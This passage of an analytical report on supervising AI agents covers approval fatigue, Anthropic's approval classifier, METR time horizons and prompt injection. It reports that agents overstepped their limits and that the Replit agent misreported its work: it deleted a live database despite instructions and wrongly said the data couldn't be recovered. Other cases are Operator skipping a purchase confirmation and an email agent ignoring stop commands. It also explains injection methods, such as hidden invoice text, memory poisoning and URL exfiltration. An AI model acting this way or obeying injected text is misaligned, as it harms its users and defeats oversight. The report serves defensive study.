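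*Reviewing afterwards* comes too late to prevent the action, but it lets the owner undo a reversible mistake and keep the agent from repeating it. If she notices that a payment to Harlow Print went to the wrong account, she can correct the agent's notes before the next one. To do this, she needs a record of what the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. While 57% watched their agents and intervened when needed, only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

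Reviewing the finished code is not enough, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in it. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages are rough because volunteers were describing their own habits, but people have little reason to exaggerate how carelessly they approve things.

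Many people combine these methods and also restrict the agent before it starts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people supervised an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits in advance but still felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

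### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) uses the term *approval fatigue* for people's tendency to pay less attention to requests over time. It reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic compares the 97% approval rate with how users respond to Claude's plans. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read at least some of them. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more attention they pay to plans.

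Users' settings are better evidence that many find the prompts a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed, and experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than new ones. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking, and some of these rules allow any command.

Overall, 62% of users have either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A user who clicks that out of impatience can grant lasting permission. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

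Even an alert user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

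### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

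The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The classifier is a language model that reviews proposed actions in place of the user. In the version Anthropic described in March, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

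Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed. The remaining numbers in this table follow from those counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Human review added little because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

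The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly. But fatigue can't be the main reason the overall refusal rate was low, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs.

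The study's main weakness is that the task was artificial and the testers had nothing to lose. A developer working on her own company's database might read the commands more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a bad experience. And because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the results reveal little about borderline cases.

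Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Readers need that figure to judge the classifier, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, which is low enough for practical use.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if agents can run longer without interruption. These problems don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but 13.6% is still a poor estimate of how well people review agents in general.

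People did much better in Yan's independent study, conducted in August 2026. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The approval prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to review every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to participants, who blocked 54% of the unrequested ones.

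A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. This group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, yet participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

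The 60% and the 13.6% aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for unrequested actions, some of them quite mild. Nothing real was at stake in Yan's simulation either, so low stakes alone can't explain Anthropic's low figure. People probably review better when requests are few and easy to understand. An agent that works all day can meet those conditions only if something else handles most of its actions.

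### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026, looking at sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

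Users chose their own mode, so this comparison doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow this advice, the riskiest work happens under manual approval, so more harm would occur there even if both methods worked equally well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags one in 100 sessions with manual approval and three in 100 with the classifier. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six with manual approval would involve serious harm (6.3% of 100), compared with about seven with the classifier (2.4% of 300). Anthropic hasn't published how often it flags each kind of session, so it's unclear which mode has the lower overall rate of harm.

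### What does an 89% catch rate mean over many actions?

A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands will still let some through if an agent attempts enough of them. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands and the classifier's decisions are independent, the chance that it blocks all ten is

0.89<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.31.

So there is a 69% chance that at least one command gets through, and on average 1.1 will.

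Independence means that a mistake on one command does not make a mistake on the next more likely. This is unrealistic, because mistakes often have a common cause. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had consented. Suppose an owner writes "clean up my mailbox" and her agent starts deleting messages permanently. A classifier that takes her words as consent to the first deletion will probably do the same for the next nine.

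In the extreme case, the ten commands are so similar that the classifier blocks either all or none of them. The chance that it blocks all ten is then 89%, compared with 31% if its decisions were independent. But all ten get through 11% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent decisions. The average number of misses is 1.1 in both cases. Correlated errors therefore make failures rarer but much larger. The same errors can also affect many people at once, because customers of the same company rely on the same classifier.

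After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run instead. Ending the run protects a sleeping owner better than an unanswered prompt would, although it may leave a task half finished.

The 89% may also be too optimistic for less obvious dangers. Anthropic's March test included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the classifier missed 81% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous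 tasks. They attribute this to a different kind of workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode in terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users can still switch to manual approval, but if they keep the default, a model decides whether to approve the agent's actions.

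The evidence for this change is weaker outside programming. Anthropic's published data cover only Claude Code, where users can often restore an earlier version of a file. Users can't undo the disclosure if an agent sends a confidential document to the wrong client. Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to improve the classifier in its other products, but it has not published measurements of how well the classifier works there.

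Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees with Anthropic that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he is concerned that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's good results against it. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

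Restricting an agent's access, for example with a read-only token, still works when both the classifier and the owner miss something. But the invoice agent can't pay a bill without access to money, so its owner would need a narrower restriction, such as a bank account that holds only €1,000.

### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays a printer's bills probably wouldn't.

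The requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

*Article 14*, the official text published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification,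 such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

An approval button alone may not meet the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system if the person clicking it approves nearly everything. Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring that overseers can remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness may not change much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, though learning about the problems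 probably doesn't make developers careless.

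## How often do long tasks go wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

How much checking an agent needs depends partly on how often it makes mistakes by itself, and small error rates add up over a long task. In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p<sup>n</sup>*. For 100 steps, this gives

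0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37 and 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails most 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right completes nine out of ten. An owner watching individual steps would hardly notice the difference.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same model to calculate that the success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. It falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A language model that improves only slightly on short tests can therefore improve much more on long tasks.

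The effect of errors also depends on whether the work is one long task or many separate ones. At 99% accuracy per step, the invoice agent gets all five of its calls right for about 95% of bills. It has only a 5% chance of processing sixty bills without a mistake, but a mistake on one bill doesn't affect the others, so the owner should expect about three bad bills. If the agent were writing a program in 300 steps and any error broke it, the program would fail about 95% of the time.

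### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

The simple model is too pessimistic because agents can fix some of their mistakes. When the bank's reply got lost, the invoice agent searched for the payment before trying again. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

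Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. But an agent can repair only errors that it notices and can undo, and many payments and most sent emails can't be undone.

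Independence can also fail in the other direction, because one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, kept the correct total through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

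The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower by turn 100, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors rose, probably because models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. One version of GPT-5 handled more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. This kind of error is therefore probably less of a concern for current agents than for those of 2024. Better reasoning may not prevent errors caused by a false note in an agent's memory, because the agent can reason correctly from a wrong account number.

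### METR's time horizon and Ord's half-life

Counting steps works badly for real tasks, because one agent may need 20 tool calls for a job that takes another 200. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

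Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon, *T*<sub>50</sub>, is then a half-life, and the chance of success is

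*S*(*t*) = 0.5<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

Under the formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 of the 50% horizon, which readers can check against METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
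| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | At least 5 h 9 min | About 4 hours |

The first row comes from Ord, who considered the result close enough given the noise. The second comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, the 16 hours come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the four hours from technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

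All three models have shorter 80% horizons than Ord's formula predicts. METR's original paper found the same pattern more widely, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's formula predicts that they would be about three times shorter.

Mythos Preview provides the weakest of the three tests. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which would put the predicted 80% horizon between 2.7 and 17.7 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because only five of the 228 take people that long. Many of the human times for long tasks are also estimates, since METR (2026) had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

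The gap between Opus 4.5's predicted and reported horizons is harder to dismiss. The older set had just 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*, so both of the model's horizons are rough. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. But a 20% cut would reduce the prediction only to 74 minutes, still nearly three times the reported figure.

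### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds one number, *κ*, to Ord's formula:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>*κ*</sup>)

*λ* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the curve fits METR's short 80% horizons much better than a constant failure rate does.

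This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its two reported horizons would require a *κ* of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of *κ* for it was close to those for other models.

However, the same curve can appear even if the failure rate never changes during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

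| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 98% | 63% | 80% |
| 97 minutes | 89% | 11% | 50% |

Ord's formula holds exactly for each kind of task, but across all of them the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, rather than the third that the formula predicts. The failure rate seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

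On METR tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve alone can't show whether failure rates fall within a task. Repeated runs can help, because with a constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. In METR's data it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Success on one run therefore makes success on the next more likely than a constant rate allows, even after accounting for differences in task difficulty.

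Zhao finds no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence from the older data that they rise for the five strongest models. But that rise might occur because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and for newer data it disappears if Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports checking the results.

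The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If success rates hardly change over that range, a small error in the fitted curve can shift the 80% horizon a lot. This may partly explain Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

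These disagreements matter most for short, routine jobs that must nearly always succeed, such as paying a bill. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. A Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of up to about 50 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

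### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's chart ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of the autumn. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work to estimate how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear requests and faulty tools.

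These figures are far below METR's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. METR's times come from people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam calculates larger gaps, of 33 and 41 times, but he compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation of METR's chart rather than measurements of the same models. Part of the gap is probably real, because people's requests at work are often vague and nobody selected them for automatic scoring.

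Very few of METR's tasks also punish mistakes, according to METR's own list of differences from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A coding agent can break a program five times and still succeed if the sixth version passes, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier five times has failed regardless of what it does next.

### Would the agent succeed again tomorrow?

An owner who lets an agent run unattended needs it to succeed every time, and a single test can't show that it will. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only about 33% of the time.

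In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each of 191 tasks. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could.

Each task's consistency score was (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of successful runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

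The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of data. Many did worse when someone reworded the request, so an owner who has tested "pay routine invoices" can't assume that "settle the usual bills" will work as well. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they hadn't clearly improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which an agent needs to do to ask for help on the right tasks.

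Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall gains in reliability over 24 months. Agents may still fail less often than they used to, because the researchers designed their reliability scores to be separate from accuracy, so a model that solves many more tasks can still get a similar score. Their separate safety measure improved, with the newest models breaking fewer rules in the airline cases, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The study used one harness per test, and a language model judged the violations, so other agents could do better or worse.

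METR's data seem to show more consistency. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. But many of METR's tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model, and repeated failures count as consistent too. An owner learns least from one good run on the tasks in between, where the result is uncertain.

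Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. This may be one reason the companies Pan and colleagues studied mostly keep their agents' runs short.

### Three accidents

Success rates also count every failure equally, whether the agent gives a wrong answer or destroys a company's records. In three well-known accidents, the harm depended mainly on what the agent could change and whether anyone could undo the changes.

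In early 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees. Rabanser and colleagues note that Operator bypassed the confirmation it was supposed to request before any purchase. The loss was small, but the same mistake with a non-refundable flight would have been expensive. A card with a low spending limit would have limited the loss on any purchase.

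In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts coding tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The instruction was only text, and the agent had full access to the live data during development. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it, but an owner who believed the agent might have given up.

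In the third accident, which Yan recounts, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. She had tried this on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the context into a summary, which by her account left out her instruction to wait. She told the agent from her phone to stop, but this had no effect, so she ran to her computer to end the program.

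The compaction would not have removed an approval rule in the harness or a token that allowed the agent to read email but not delete it. The command the agent uses determines whether an owner can recover deleted email. Many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for about 30 days, but an agent with full access can also empty the bin.

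## How can text from a stranger take over an agent?

Summer Yue's agent deleted her email by accident, but a stranger could try to cause the same damage on purpose by writing to her. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command to the database separately from the text typed into the form. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they receive instructions and data in the same context.

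The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in *jailbreaking*, where users try to get a model to break its own rules.

### Instructions and data in one context

When the invoice agent opens a bill, the harness adds the bill's text to a context that already contains the owner's instructions and the tool descriptions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some companies train their models to prioritize the owner's instructions over text from third parties. This makes a model more likely to ignore a stranger's instructions, but it is only a learned tendency, and new wording may get past it.

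Suppose a bill arrives that looks like one of Harlow Print's, but a scammer has added a passage in white letters on a white background. The owner wouldn't see it if she opened the file, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else. In the passage, the scammer claims that the owner wants certain emails forwarded to an outside address. If the model treats this as a genuine request, it generates a call to search the mailbox and then one to send an email, using tools it already has. Both calls are correctly formed, and nothing in their format shows that a stranger prompted them.

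The scammer could also print a false account number on the bill. That is ordinary invoice fraud, which works on people too, and code that compares account numbers would catch it. An injection is harder to guard against because it can make the agent use any of its tools, including those unrelated to paying bills.

An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would be safe from injections but wouldn't be very useful. If Harlow Print asks customers to quote the invoice number, the agent should include it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent asked to summarise a software problem on the website GitLab. It reads that the problem depends on another one and usefully decides to summarise both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it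 changes the task. The source is often hard to establish, and deciding how much change is acceptable takes judgement.

Sometimes the stranger's text is itself the task, as when programmers have a coding agent work through *issues*, the problem reports that people post about a software project. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen gave three coding agents issues written to cause harm, and 66.5% of the issues got past every safeguard, according to Vaughan (2026). None of the refusals came from the software around the model. Training a model to distrust text from third parties helps less here, because the user has asked the agent to do what the stranger wrote.

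### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could control, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A useful personal agent tends to meet all three conditions, because the tasks its owner wants done require them.

| Condition | Why the invoice agent meets it | What the owner loses by removing it |
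|---|---|---|
| Private data | It searches the mailbox and past payments | It can't check a bill against earlier ones |
| Untrusted content | Anyone can send her an email | It can't handle a bill from a new supplier |
| A way to send data out | It writes to suppliers | She has to send every reply herself |

An agent that can read and send email meets all three conditions without any other tool. Taking away its permission to send email may not be enough, because an agent that can open web pages can also leak data by including stolen text in the address it requests. Whoever runs the website can then read that text. Loading a picture from a website can leak data the same way, so it makes sense that Meta's Sentinel checks everything Muse sends to the internet.

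The three conditions apply only to data theft. To make an agent delete email or pay a scammer, an attacker needs only a way to reach the agent, and the agent needs a tool that can do the damage. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026), a blog post about research by the security company Zscaler, describes two active campaigns against coding agents. In one, attackers hid payment instructions on a fake website for a software library. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested paid the attackers.

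### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security discovered that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails, documents and chats. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, Copilot retrieved the email later, when the victim asked it a work question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that instructions hidden in the email then made Copilot find other private information and put it in a request the attacker could observe. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, didn't need a tool for paying, deleting or sending email, so an assistant that seems only to read can still do harm.

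Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered five months very long for a repair, and said one reason was the time it took to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity but didn't know of anyone having used it against customers.

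According to Reddy and Gujral in *EchoLeak*, the email got past a classifier Microsoft had built to detect injections. Gruss said a lasting solution would need a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. His company sells protection for agents, so it benefits when customers worry, but Microsoft's own severity rating suggests he wasn't exaggerating this flaw.

Researchers found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

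### How an injection can wait in memory

Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent reads a hostile email and saves a note saying that Harlow Print has a new account number and that the owner has approved it. The agent pays nobody that day, so its log looks normal. On Friday a genuine bill arrives from Harlow Print. The agent finds the note and pays the scammer. The hostile email isn't in Friday's context, and the note looks like any other record the agent has made. Deleting the email on Tuesday wouldn't have prevented the payment, because the note would still have been there.

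Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let attackers plant instructions in the app's memory through an untrusted document or website. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The fix checks the web addresses ChatGPT connects to, which makes it harder to get data out but doesn't address the planted memory. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that a person at least check each new memory before the software saves it.

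OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to isolate and review stored context, and to make sure it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. OpenClaw's rule against moving untrusted material into long-term memory helps only if the software still has a record of where a note came from, and a model can easily lose that information when it summarises an email.

### The Trajectory Labs test

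Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, resist injections. Trajectory Labs tested versions from July 2026 on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The counts in this table are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

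| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with the approval classifier | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

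*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If all 720 attacks are independent, the bound is about 0.4%. But a model that ignores an attack once will probably ignore it again, so ten runs of the same scenario aren't ten independent tests. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to attacks similar to the ones in the test.

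The same problem affects the comparison with Codex. Its 42 failures under automatic review could have come from as few as five scenarios, so Claude's lead in that setting is less certain than the percentages make it look. The gap in the full-access setting is much harder to explain by chance. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

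The attacks were also limited because their designers had tuned them on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than on the models in the test. A determined attacker could practise on the current model. Anthropic may have fixed some of the older model's particular weaknesses in its successors, too.

The test also shows little about how much the approval classifier helps. With permission checks bypassed, the 0.09% success rate would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to block. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, automatic review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded with full access.

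### Harder tests and independent attacks

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has better evidence that safeguards matter. Without safeguards, attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated browser environments succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. None succeeded against either model when safeguards were on. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other, the approval classifier, checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both.

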